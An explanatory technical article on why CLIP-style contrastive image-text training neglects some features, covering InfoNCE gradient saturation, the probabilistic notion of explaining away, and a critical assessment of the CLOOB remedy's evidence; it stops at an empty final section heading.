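# The explaining-away problem in CLIP-style models: why contrastive image-text training relies on some features and neglects others

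## How CLIP is trained and what it means to neglect a feature

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to relate images to text. OpenAI published it in 2021, and many later models follow the same approach. The network is trained on images from the web and their captions, and its task is to match each image to its caption. It can do this very well while relying on only a few features of the images, where a feature is any property that can vary, such as colour, shape, object type or printed text. Fürst, Rumetshofer and colleagues (2021), in *CLOOB*, called this CLIP's "explaining away" problem, borrowing a term from probability theory. How well the term fits depends on how the training loss is calculated.

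### Matching captions to images

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a standard vision network (a ResNet or a Vision Transformer) for the images and a Transformer for the captions. The model maps each encoder's output into a shared space with a separate linear map, then scales it to length one to get the embedding. The dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, and it serves as their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss depends on the images and captions only through these similarities, so anything in an image that doesn't change them doesn't affect the loss.

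Each training batch of N image-caption pairs gives N × N similarities, of which N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. For any one caption, the other N − 1 images in the batch are its negatives, so the negatives are chosen at random. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) attributes CLIP's very large batches to this random selection, since a small batch seldom contains varied negatives. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, drawn from a dataset of 400 million.

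CLIP's developers first trained models to predict the words of each caption. A Transformer trained this way learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occurred but not their order. Switching from predicting words to matching images with captions made learning another four times more efficient. Web captions for similar pictures vary a great deal in wording, so picking the right caption is potentially much easier than reproducing it. Unlike word prediction, which gives a model some use for every feature the words describe, matching requires only enough features to tell the candidate captions apart.

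### The InfoNCE loss and its temperature

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image i, $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption and τ for a positive number, the temperature. CLIP's loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}+\ln\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption i, out of all N images. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this kind of loss under the name InfoNCE. A model that gives every option equal probability has a loss of ln N, which is 6.24 for a batch of 512, and a model that is certain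 and right about every pair has a loss of zero.

A loss near zero does not mean that the embeddings capture everything an image and its caption share. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log N minus the loss, where N is the batch size, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sides, or how much one reveals about the other. The bound cannot exceed log N, which is nine bits for a batch of 512 and fifteen for one of 32,768. Image and caption may share far more than that, and embeddings that carry just enough information to separate the candidates reach the same loss as embeddings that carry all of it. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argued that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimated it accurately, but the representations it produced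 were no better for other tasks.

CLIP's loss divides similarities by a temperature τ because cosines span a narrow range. At τ = 1 and N = 512, a true pair with similarity 1 among negatives with similarity 0 would get a probability of about half a per cent. A small τ enlarges the differences between similarities. It also affects how much each negative counts. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) showed that the push on each negative is proportional to exp(similarity/τ). A negative with a similarity of 0.5 therefore receives 2.7 times the push of one with a similarity of 0.3 at τ = 0.2, and 17 times the push at τ = 0.07. As τ approaches zero, only the most similar negative matters, and Wang and Liu found that a model trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful. A very small temperature also drives apart items that are close in meaning. CLIP learns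 its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot fall below 0.01.

### How the gradient runs out

The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser how to change the embeddings. Take one caption y, with true image $x_1$ and negatives $x_2$ to $x_N$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to image j. The caption's term in the loss is

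$$L(y) = -\frac{x_1\cdot y}{\tau}+\ln\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y/\tau)$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(x_1-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j x_j\Big)$$

The sum still contains the true image, with weight $p_1$, or p for short. Moving it out of the sum leaves (1 − p)$x_1$, and the weights on the negatives now add up to 1 − p as well. So 1 − p comes out as a common factor:

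$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}\Big(x_1-\sum_{j=2}^{N}q_j x_j\Big),\qquad q_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p}$$

The bracket gives a direction, towards the true image and away from a weighted average of the negatives. The factor in front approaches zero as p approaches one, so InfoNCE saturates even if the model could still learn from moving in that direction. In *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021) derived the same factor for models that match two altered copies of one image, and showed that it multiplies the gradients for both the true partner and every negative.

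Some numbers help. Suppose a batch holds 512 product photographs, each with a different name printed on the pack, and each caption repeats the name. The encoders have learned to pick up the printed name, and it alone makes every true pair 0.8 more similar than any mismatch. With τ = 0.07,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+511\,e^{-0.8/0.07}}\approx 0.994$$

and the gradient is about 0.6% of its unsaturated size. Now consider the colour of the pack, which the captions also mention, and suppose that encoding it would widen the gap from 0.8 to 0.9. The loss would fall from 0.0055 to 0.0013, a saving of 0.004. Had colour been learned before anything else, the same widening, from 0 to 0.1, would have saved 1.42, more than three hundred times as much. Colour is no less visible and no less relevant than before. There is just very little loss left for it to remove.

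The result in this example depends on the negatives, the batch size and the temperature. If a single negative carries the same printed name as the true image, p falls to about one half and the gradient returns to half its full size. With ten such negatives the factor is 0.91, and colour becomes useful again. A larger batch raises the factor, while a lower temperature can shrink it. In a batch of 32,768 at τ = 0.07, the original gap of 0.8 leaves a factor of 26%, but at τ = 0.01 even a gap of 0.2 leaves less than a hundredth of a per cent. A small gradient also does not necessarily mean slow learning. CLIP's optimiser, Adam, rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which largely offsets a shrinkage that affects all pairs equally. It does not offset differences between pairs, so those still unresolved dominate the update and those already solved by the printed name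 contribute almost nothing.

Experiments support both the factor and its dependence on batch size. Yeh and colleagues removed the factor by leaving the true pair out of the denominator. Linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.8% to 65.9% at a batch size of 256 but only from 65.1% to 66.1% at 1,024, as expected if large batches already keep p low. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more directly in an image-text model. In *Which Negatives Matter?*, they fine-tuned Long-CLIP, a variant of CLIP for long captions, on detailed descriptions in batches of 128. Within the first pass over the data, the loss was below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured. Over the whole run, the gradient was numerically zero in 47% of measurements.

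The model could still learn more well after the standard loss had leveled off. With a modified loss that requires a wider gap from negatives whose captions resemble the true one, its error in finding the right image for a held-out caption fell from 20.5% to 15.1%. An average loss below 0.001 in a batch of 128 implies that the model gave every true partner a probability above three quarters, so the pairs it still confused must mostly have been in different batches. Liu and colleagues started from a strong trained model and used small batches, so saturation may have been less severe in CLIP's original training, which started from scratch and used 32,768 pairs per batch.

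### Explaining away in probability

In probability, explaining away means that confirming one cause of an observation can make another cause less likely. The usual reference is Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake are independent, each has a probability of 0.1, and an alarm rings if either happens. The alarm rings with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so once it has rung, the probability of a burglary is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If a radio report then confirms an earthquake, the probability of a burglary drops back to 0.1, because the alarm would have rung anyway and is no longer evidence of a burglary. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, give a similar example in which the pavement is wet and learning that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely.

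Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, pointed out that the opposite can also happen, so that confirming one cause raises belief in another. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the exact condition. For independent causes a and b and an observed effect c, explaining away occurs when

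$$P(c\mid a,b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,\bar b) < P(c\mid a,\bar b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,b)$$

where a bar means that the cause is absent. For the alarm this reads 1 × 0 < 1 × 1. The inequality turns round when the effect depends on both causes together. Their example is smoke, which makes it more likely that there was an ignition source if one learns that flammable material was present.

Contrastive training has counterparts to both patterns. The printed product names play the role of the earthquake, since they account for the pairing and leave little for colour to explain. But suppose the true image shows a red cube and its 510 negatives are half red balls and half blue cubes. Colour alone rules out the blue cubes and lowers the loss from 6.24 to 5.55. Adding shape then lowers it to nearly zero. Here learning one feature increases how much the other can reduce the loss. Which pattern holds depends on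 the negatives, so whether a feature will be neglected can't be determined from the loss formula alone.

The analogy holds in that credit for an observed fact is limited, so what one factor receives is not available to the next. It fails on what happens to the losing factor. Lowering one's belief in a burglary to 0.1 is the correct inference and loses no information. Henrion and Druzdzel's main example shows how easily such a belief recovers. Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance, and the probability that he is getting a cold rises from 0.08 to 0.52. Paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat and hence an allergy, which lowers the probability of a cold to about 0.27 in their model. Then a dog barks next door, which offers another explanation for the prints, and the probability of a cold rises back to 0.44. The belief could recover because the reasoner kept the hypothesis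 throughout. An encoder that never learned to represent the colour of a pack cannot use it when the printed names disappear, even though the colour was in the image all along. In training, then, "explaining away" means a loss of information, which persists from one image to the next because it is in the encoder's weights.

### Reading a trained model

Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has lost a feature. The usual test of CLIP is zero-shot classification, which reuses the image-text matching task from training. A researcher writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a" followed by the class name, embeds these texts, and assigns each image to the class whose text is most similar. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, the same accuracy as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. The result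 also depends on how the class texts are worded. For example, ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the frozen image encoder's outputs on labelled images, without using the text encoder. Radford and colleagues preferred this to fine-tuning the whole network because fine-tuning can repair, and so conceal, gaps in what the encoder had learned. A zero-shot classifier is also linear, with weights that come from the text encoder, so the accuracy of a probe trained on ample data is a rough ceiling for zero-shot accuracy. On most of their datasets, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's, and it came within three points on only five. The gap suggests that image embeddings contain a good deal of information that matching against text does not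 use. It is an imperfect measure of that information, because the probe also learns from its labels exactly what the categories mean.

### Three ways to neglect a feature

A poor zero-shot score for some feature is compatible with three quite different conditions, and each has its own test.

The captions may never mention the feature. If no caption describes which way a cup's handle points, matching images to captions gives the image encoder no direct reason to encode it, though the encoder may do so anyway, for instance because handle direction correlates with something the captions do describe. Comparing the captions with the images shows whether a feature is missing from the captions. Adding the missing descriptions may not be enough to fix the problem. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), which studied models that match sound recordings to text, found that an attribute stayed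 suppressed after the training data was expanded with explicit descriptions of it, but that changing the structure of the training corpus restored it.

The encoder may not represent the feature even though the captions mention it. Researchers call this feature suppression when it happens because other features are already enough to make the match. The standard test is a linear probe, whose successes and failures both need careful interpretation. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a failed probe weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear classifier cannot recover the feature at that point in the network. For example, a linear probe identified 64.6% of speech sounds from the representation of van den Oord and colleagues' model, while a probe with one hidden layer identified 72.5%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of absence if a more flexible probe also fails, and if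 the same probe succeeds on another encoder.

A probe's success can also be misleading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that, because features are correlated, a probe that seems to detect grammatical category in a language model may be recognising particular words. Similarly, a probe for boats may be detecting water. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews safeguards, including control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. If a probe does well on those, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the representation.

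Finally, the encoder may represent the feature, but the image-text match may not use it. A probe alone cannot detect this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can carry leftover information that later computation never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training some language models on control data in which a linguistic feature did not help with the task. Probes recovered the feature about as well from those models as from models trained on ordinary data.

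To test whether a model uses a feature when matching images to captions, we can change that feature in one input and see whether the match score changes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the common version of this test. The model is given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, along with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that matches only an unordered set of concepts can't tell which is correct. If the model picks the correct caption no more often than chance, the match isn't using the pairing of colour and shape. This result doesn't show where the pairing was lost, since either encoder might have dropped it before the comparison. We can attribute the failure to how the image and caption embeddings are aligned only if probes recover the pairing from each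 embedding separately.

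## CLOOB: the claim of explaining away and the covariance remedy

CLOOB (Contrastive Leave One Out Boost) is a modified version of CLIP that a group at Johannes Kepler University Linz released as a preprint in 2021 and presented at NeurIPS in 2022. It keeps CLIP's encoders and matching task but changes the loss, and it replaces each embedding with an average of similar embeddings before comparing images with captions. Fürst and colleagues intended these changes to remedy explaining away. Their description of the problem is broad enough to cover both features the encoder never learned and features it represents but the match does not use.

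### Two accounts of the cause

In the second version of the preprint, Fürst and colleagues blamed saturation, which lets one shared feature stall the learning of the others. They listed as a separate problem that CLIP misses correlations in the data, such as which words often occur together in captions or which objects and textures often appear together in images.

In the conference version, this further problem became the stated cause of explaining away. Saturation stayed in the argument, but as a side effect that the new averaging step makes worse. The group's blog, ml-jku, attributes CLIP's focus on few features to its failure to extract enough of the co-occurrences and covariance in its data. Two features have a high covariance if they tend to be strong together and weak together across examples. The blog illustrates the idea with human memory. People can recognise a blurred cake next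 to a teacup because they have often seen the two together. Similarly, they can recognise a bedroom from its pillows and bedside lamps, even if the wall above the bed looks like an aquarium.

If saturation causes the neglect, a loss that doesn't saturate should be enough to bring the neglected features back. If missing covariance causes it, a new loss alone should help little, and the improvement should come from the averaging.

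### How retrieval changes an embedding

The averaging step uses a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that stores vectors and, given a query, returns something close to the stored vectors most like it. The networks of the 1980s stored binary patterns. Modern Hopfield networks work with continuous vectors, hold far more of them, and usually need only one step to retrieve. If the stored vectors $u_1$ to $u_M$ are the columns of a matrix U, a query x retrieves

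$$U\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta U^{T}x)$$

To evaluate this, one multiplies the query's similarity to each stored vector by a constant β, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the stored vectors with those weights. The result is the plain average of the stored vectors at β = 0 and the stored vector nearest to the query at a very large β. Transformers use the same formula in their attention layers.

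Suppose the memory holds (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), where the first number stands for a teacup and the second for a cake. The query is (1, 0), a cup without a cake. Its similarities to the stored vectors are 0.8, 0.6 and −1. With β = 8, the weights are 0.83, 0.17 and practically zero, and the retrieved vector is about (0.77, 0.63). Retrieval has added a large cake component to the query because the stored vectors that contain a cup also contain a cake.

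CLOOB uses the current training batch as its memory, so an image's own embedding is among those it can retrieve, which weakens the effect. If the memory in the example also holds (1, 0), that vector gets 80% of the weight and the result is only (0.95, 0.12). The neighbours' influence depends on their number and their similarity to the query. In a batch of 512 in which every other image has a similarity of 0.3 to the query, the query's own embedding would get 35% of the weight.

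There are two memories, U for the image embeddings of the batch and V for the caption embeddings. Each image x and caption y sends a query to both, which gives four retrieved vectors:

- $U_x$, an average of images similar to the image
- $U_y$, an average of images similar to the caption
- $V_x$, an average of captions similar to the image
- $V_y$, an average of captions similar to the caption

CLOOB scales all four vectors to length one, then compares $U_x$ with $U_y$ and $V_x$ with $V_y$. A pair scores well in CLIP if the image and caption embeddings point the same way, but in CLOOB it scores well if they retrieve the same neighbours among both the images and the captions. Fürst and colleagues decided against comparing $U_x$ with $V_y$ because that similarity depends on both memories at once, which they expected to make it noisier.

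Retrieval cannot restore a feature that the encoders have lost altogether. A retrieved vector is always an average of stored embeddings, so it won't vary with the colour of a pack if none of those embeddings do. CLOOB can recover a lost feature only if comparing retrieved vectors changes what the encoders learn.

### The mean and the weighted covariance

The argument that it does so rests on an exact rewriting of the retrieved vector. Let p be the vector of weights that the softmax produces from a vector a of similarities. Its derivative with respect to a is the matrix

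$$J=\beta\,(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{T})$$

If all similarities are zero, every stored vector has the weight 1/M. Moving from there to the actual similarities, and averaging J along the way to get a matrix $J^m$, gives

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\beta a)=\tfrac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}+J^{m}a$$

Here **1** is a vector of ones. Setting $a=U^Tx$ and multiplying by U turns this into

$$U_x=\bar u+\mathrm{Cov}(U,x)\,x,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(U,x)=U J^{m}U^{T}$$

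The first term, $\bar u$, is the plain average of the memory. The second contains a weighted covariance matrix. For features k and l, using J at a single set of weights, its entry is

$$\beta\Big(\sum_i p_i u_{ik}u_{il}-\sum_i p_i u_{ik}\sum_i p_i u_{il}\Big)$$

This is β times the covariance of the two features, with stored vectors weighted more heavily the more similar they are to the query. It is a covariance within the images or within the captions, unlike the cross-covariance between the two that appears in linear models of the matching task.

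Before scaling to length one, the similarity of a true pair in the image memory is therefore

$$U_x\cdot U_y=(\bar u+\mathrm{Cov}(U,x)x)\cdot(\bar u+\mathrm{Cov}(U,y)y)$$

A group of images in which several features vary together has large covariances. If the image and the caption both give most of their weight to that group, the product can be large. Maximising the product therefore rewards the encoders for representing features that occur together and for placing an image and its caption near the same groups. Fürst and colleagues concluded that retrieval reinforces the covariance structure of the data.

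The teacup example supports a more modest claim. The mean of its three stored vectors is (0.13, 0.47), and the covariance term adds (0.63, 0.17). About three quarters of the cake component therefore comes from the mean, which retrieval adds to every query, whether or not the query contains a cup. If a batch's embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the mean would be near zero and nearly all of the retrieved vector would come from the covariance term. Even then, the formula describes only one retrieval from a given memory, so it doesn't show whether an encoder trained this way will learn a feature it would otherwise have missed.

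### A loss without the saturation factor

Averaging makes the vectors more alike, so matched pairs reach a high similarity sooner and InfoNCE saturates more. For this reason CLOOB replaces InfoNCE with InfoLOOB, which leaves the true pair out of the denominator. For one caption y with true image $x_1$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{LOOB}}(y)=-\frac{x_1\cdot y}{\tau}+\ln\sum_{j=2}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y/\tau)$$

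and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LOOB}}}{\partial y}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(x_1-\sum_{j=2}^{N}q_jx_j\Big)$$

where the weights $q_j$ add up to one over the negatives. Because this sum never includes the true image, the factor 1 − p does not arise. The direction is the same as with InfoNCE, but the gradient no longer fades as the model becomes certain of the match.

In the earlier example of the product photographs, learning the pack's colour after the printed names widened the gap between true pairs and mismatches by 0.1, which reduced the InfoNCE loss by only 0.004. The same change reduces the InfoLOOB loss by 0.1/0.07, or 1.43, whatever the starting gap, so learning colour is as useful after the names as before them.

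The same is true of any other change that widens the gap by 0.1, such as responding more strongly to the names or memorising peculiarities of the training pairs. InfoLOOB removes the saturation that slows learning, but it does not direct learning towards the neglected feature. The similarities that Fürst and colleagues measured on held-out pairs suggest that this matters. Without retrieval, InfoLOOB pushed many matched pairs to a cosine similarity of one. They described this as overfitting and considered it implausible, because an image and its caption never carry exactly the same information. When a matched pair had high similarity, its mismatched pairs tended to have high similarity too. Adding retrieval largely removed the problem.

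InfoLOOB has two other weaknesses. The first is that when the negatives are very dissimilar, the denominator is small and the loss varies greatly from batch to batch. Retrieval makes the negatives more alike, which enlarges the denominator, and it reduced the variance in tests on artificial Gaussian data. The second is that the gradient for 1/τ keeps growing as the model separates matches from mismatches. CLOOB therefore fixes 1/τ at 30, the best of four values tried, whereas CLIP learns it.

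The theoretical case for InfoLOOB rests on how it bounds mutual information. InfoNCE gives a lower bound that is limited by the batch size, while InfoLOOB gives an upper bound under certain conditions and does not have this limit. However, maximising an upper bound does not in general increase the mutual information itself. Fürst and colleagues answered that the dominant part of the gradient pushes the score towards the true conditional probability of the caption given the image. That would make the score more accurate for whole image-caption pairs, but it does not show how many separate features contribute to the score.

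### Accuracy on labelled images

Fürst and colleagues trained CLIP and CLOOB on two datasets. Conceptual Captions has about 2.9 million web images with filtered captions. The other dataset is a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. Its captions are poorer, and some contain camera settings or web addresses. The batches held 512 pairs for Conceptual Captions and 1,024 for the YFCC subset.

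On Conceptual Captions, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 20.3% with CLIP to 24.0% with CLOOB, averaged over five runs of 31 epochs (passes through the data). After 128 epochs, CLIP reached 21.3% and CLOOB 25.7%, so longer training did not close the gap. CLOOB took slightly more compute, at 148 GPU hours against 141 for CLIP. Accuracy on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, fell from 7.7% with CLIP to 6.4% with CLOOB, but the variation between runs was large enough to account for the difference. Other losses were much too large for that variation to explain, including a drop from 50.2% to 41.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday categories such as cats and trucks.

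CLOOB's improvement on YFCC depends on the baseline. CLOOB reached 35.7% on ImageNet, while OpenAI had reported 31.3% for a CLIP model trained on the same YFCC subset. The CLIP model that the CLOOB developers trained themselves reached 34.6%. They based their code on OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation whose documentation, *open clip*, gives 32.7% for the same type of image encoder on the same subset. The three CLIP results span 3.3 points, and CLOOB is 1.1 points above the best of them. That 1.1 points is the fairest estimate of the gain, because the 34.6% model is the closest to CLOOB in code and training set-up.

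The next table compares that baseline with CLOOB, both with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last two columns show linear probes.

| Test (accuracy in %) | CLIP, zero-shot | CLOOB, zero-shot | CLIP, probe | CLOOB, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 21.8 | 28.9 | 50.9 | 56.2 |
| Country211 (where a photo was taken) | 6.9 | 7.9 | 19.5 | 20.6 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 48.0 | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
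| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 7.9 | 8.1 | 82.5 | 78.9 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 27.2 | 25.3 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet V2 (new photos, same classes) | 33.4 | 34.6 | 60.2 | 58.7 |

CLOOB has the higher zero-shot accuracy on seven of these eight tests. The exception is UCF101, where models have to recognise an action from the middle frame of a video. The appendix adds twelve more datasets, and CLOOB is ahead on thirteen of the twenty. It does best on birds, flowers and food, and tends to do worse on sets with a few broad categories. With the largest encoder, for example, it gained 11 points on bird species and lost 10 on CIFAR-10. On FER2013, a set of facial expressions, accuracy dropped from 31.4% to 16.3%. ImageNet V2 improved by about as much as ImageNet, but its photographs resemble the originals,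 so it does not test what happens when a familiar shortcut fails.

### Separating the loss from the retrieval

To find out which change was responsible, Fürst and colleagues trained models with each change alone and with both together, all with 1/τ fixed at 30. These are the zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet:

| Model | Conceptual Captions, 31 epochs | Conceptual Captions, 128 epochs | YFCC, 28 epochs |
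|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 21.7% | 22.8% | 34.0% |
| InfoLOOB | 22.1% | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| InfoNCE with retrieval | 19.0% | 20.3% | 30.4% |
| InfoLOOB with retrieval (CLOOB) | 24.2% | 25.6% | 35.7% |

Changing only the loss had almost no effect on Conceptual Captions and lowered accuracy on YFCC. The main text of the preprint states that InfoLOOB generally improves CLIP, but the appendix states the opposite. The results support the appendix. After 31 epochs on Conceptual Captions, InfoLOOB alone did better than CLIP on only three of eight datasets. This is evidence against the simpler account, in which saturation alone keeps CLIP from learning more features. It doesn't rule saturation out, because overfitting under InfoLOOB may have cancelled a benefit. Yeh and colleagues did see an improvement when they removed the same factor in models that match two copies of one image.

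Retrieval alone did even worse, lowering accuracy by 2.5 to 3.6 points. The developers attribute this to averaging, which they say increases the saturation of InfoNCE. Only the combination helped, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points over plain InfoNCE. On Conceptual Captions this is less than the headline gain of 3.7 points, partly because plain InfoNCE did better here than in the main comparison. Fixing the temperature may therefore account for some of the reported advantage.

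The combination's success has at least two possible explanations. Retrieval may bring in covariance that CLIP misses, while InfoLOOB prevents saturation from cancelling the benefit. Or InfoLOOB may be a good loss that tends to overfit, with retrieval acting as a regulariser that prevents extreme solutions. The second explanation does not require any neglected features, and it agrees with the developers' finding that retrieval stabilises InfoLOOB. One could distinguish the two by averaging each embedding with randomly chosen members of the batch, which would make the negatives more alike without favouring features that occur together. The ablations do not include such a model.

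### Eigenvalues and uniformity

The most direct evidence on covariance comes from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which give the variance along perpendicular directions. ml-jku counts the largest eigenvalues that together make up 99% of the total and calls them effective. An encoder that places all images along one line has one effective eigenvalue, and an encoder that uses a hundred directions about equally has about a hundred. The number rose consistently during training in the models with retrieval. The blog shows this rise only relative to an earlier epoch, so we can't tell which model ended with the highest number.

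The appendix plots the eigenvalues, which Fürst and colleagues computed from the 13,330 validation images of Conceptual Captions. Without retrieval, neither the InfoNCE model nor the InfoLOOB model added many effective eigenvalues during training. With retrieval, the InfoNCE model started with few and gained steadily, while the InfoLOOB model started with many and gained further. Retrieval therefore appears to spread the variance over more directions with either loss.

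However, more directions did not reliably mean better performance. InfoNCE with retrieval kept gaining effective eigenvalues but had the lowest ImageNet accuracy in all three sets of ablations. Directions also do not correspond to features in any simple way. A single feature such as object type, with its thousands of values, can take up many directions. Extra directions can also hold noise or image details unrelated to the caption.

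Strengthening a correlation by itself reduces the number of effective eigenvalues, so it is also odd that amplifying co-occurrences should increase it. If two features have equal variance and are uncorrelated, their eigenvalues are equal and both count as effective. If the features always vary together, one eigenvalue is zero and the count falls to one. One possible explanation for the increase is that averaging draws the retrieved vectors together, so the encoders have to spread the original embeddings further apart to keep the pairs distinguishable. That would account for the measurements, but the encoders could spread the embeddings using any features that separate the pairs, not necessarily the ones that CLIP neglects.

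The other measurement concerns how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere. For n embeddings, Fürst and colleagues computed Ajne's statistic,

$$A_n=\frac{n}{4}-\frac{1}{\pi n}\sum_{i<j}\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

in which a high value means an uneven distribution. If all embeddings coincide, the angles are zero and the statistic is n/4. If all are at right angles to each other, it is 1/4. Models trained with InfoLOOB had lower values than models trained with InfoNCE, for images and captions alike, so their embeddings were more evenly spread.

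The statistic is a poor guide to what the embeddings contain. An encoder that gave each image a random direction would score about 1/4, as would one whose embeddings were all at right angles to each other. An encoder that placed half the images at one point and the other half at the opposite point would score zero, which is better, even though its embeddings would distinguish only two kinds of image.

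### Were neglected features recovered?

Higher zero-shot accuracy could come from new features in the image encoder, better alignment between class descriptions and images, or better weighting of features the encoder already represented. Linear probes help separate these explanations because they don't use the text encoder.

The linear probe results on ImageNet do not support the claim that CLOOB recovers neglected features. CLOOB's zero-shot accuracy was 1.1 points higher than that of the reimplemented CLIP, but its probe accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Its image encoder seems to provide slightly less linearly readable information about the classes, but that information is better used in image-text matching. Traffic signs are a natural test for a richer set of features because they differ in colour, shape and symbol, but CLOOB's probe accuracy on them was 3.6 points lower. CLOOB's probes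 were also worse on ImageNet, traffic signs and actions with both larger encoders.

The main text makes CLOOB look better because it compares CLOOB's probes with OpenAI's published figures. On traffic signs, CLOOB scored 78.9% against OpenAI's published 66.8%, but the reimplemented CLIP reached 82.5%. Fürst and colleagues also reported that they could not exactly reproduce OpenAI's probe results with OpenAI's own models, so the comparison within a single code base is more informative.

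The results for bird species are better evidence of recovery. CLOOB's probe was 5.3 points ahead with the smallest encoder and remained well ahead with the others, so information that separates the species was evidently easier to read from CLOOB's image embeddings. The probe was trained only on species names, so it is unknown whether this information was plumage colour, bill shape or the habitat in the background. CLIP may also have encoded the same information in a form less accessible to a linear probe.

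CLOOB was also better than CLIP at matching held-out images and captions from Conceptual Captions. After 128 epochs, it picked the right caption from 13,330 candidates 34.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for CLIP. Choosing among that many candidates requires finer distinctions than choosing within a training batch of 512, so the improvement suggests that CLOOB's embeddings keep more of what images and captions share. But CLOOB may instead use the same few features more precisely, for example by better separating similar objects.

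Fürst and colleagues suggested that the probe results were mixed because CLOOB uses only the more reliable patterns that occur in both images and captions, a benefit that may not show when the image encoder is tested alone. This is reasonable, but a model that is better at selecting shared features may well encode fewer features overall. If this explanation is right, CLOOB mainly addresses features that the encoder represents but the image-text match does not use, and does less for features that the encoder never learned.

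A direct test of the claim that CLOOB overcomes explaining away would need a feature that CLIP is known to neglect. One could train CLIP and CLOOB on captioned images in which either colour or shape alone is enough to match an image to its caption, check which of the two CLIP fails to encode, and probe CLOOB for it. One could then change that feature in an image and see whether the match score changes. The appendix contains ablations, probes, eigenvalues, similarity distributions and retrieval results, but no such experiment. The claim is therefore an inference from CLOOB's higher accuracy and flatter eigenvalue spectrum.

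### Common but misleading co-occurrences

The remedy could also strengthen some shortcuts. According to ml-jku, retrieval averages out spurious co-occurrences specific to one input. For example, it would weaken the signal from an umbrella left in a tea house, because the stored images of tea houses do not contain one. But the averaging depends only on how often features occur together among similar images, and a misleading combination can be very common.

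In the teacup example, retrieval added a cake to a picture that showed only a cup. This is a useful correction if there was a cake and the photograph was blurred, but the same calculation produces an error if the cup stood on an office desk. The aquarium above the bed is similar, because bedding is usually a good guide to bedrooms but a bad one in a furniture shop.

Retrieval also makes a cup alone harder to distinguish from a cup with cake. Before retrieval, the cup alone, (1, 0), and the cup with some cake, (0.8, 0.6), have a similarity of 0.8. After retrieval from the three stored vectors, their similarity is 0.997. If the memory also contains the cup alone, the similarity is 0.85, so an image's ability to retrieve its own embedding preserves much of the difference, though not all of it. The effect on the encoders is hard to predict. They might rely more on objects that usually appear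 together, since retrieval adds these anyway, or they might equally learn to encode the unusual case more strongly so that it survives the averaging. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't distinguish these outcomes, because cups and cakes occur together in them as often as they did in training.

### Larger models and later uses

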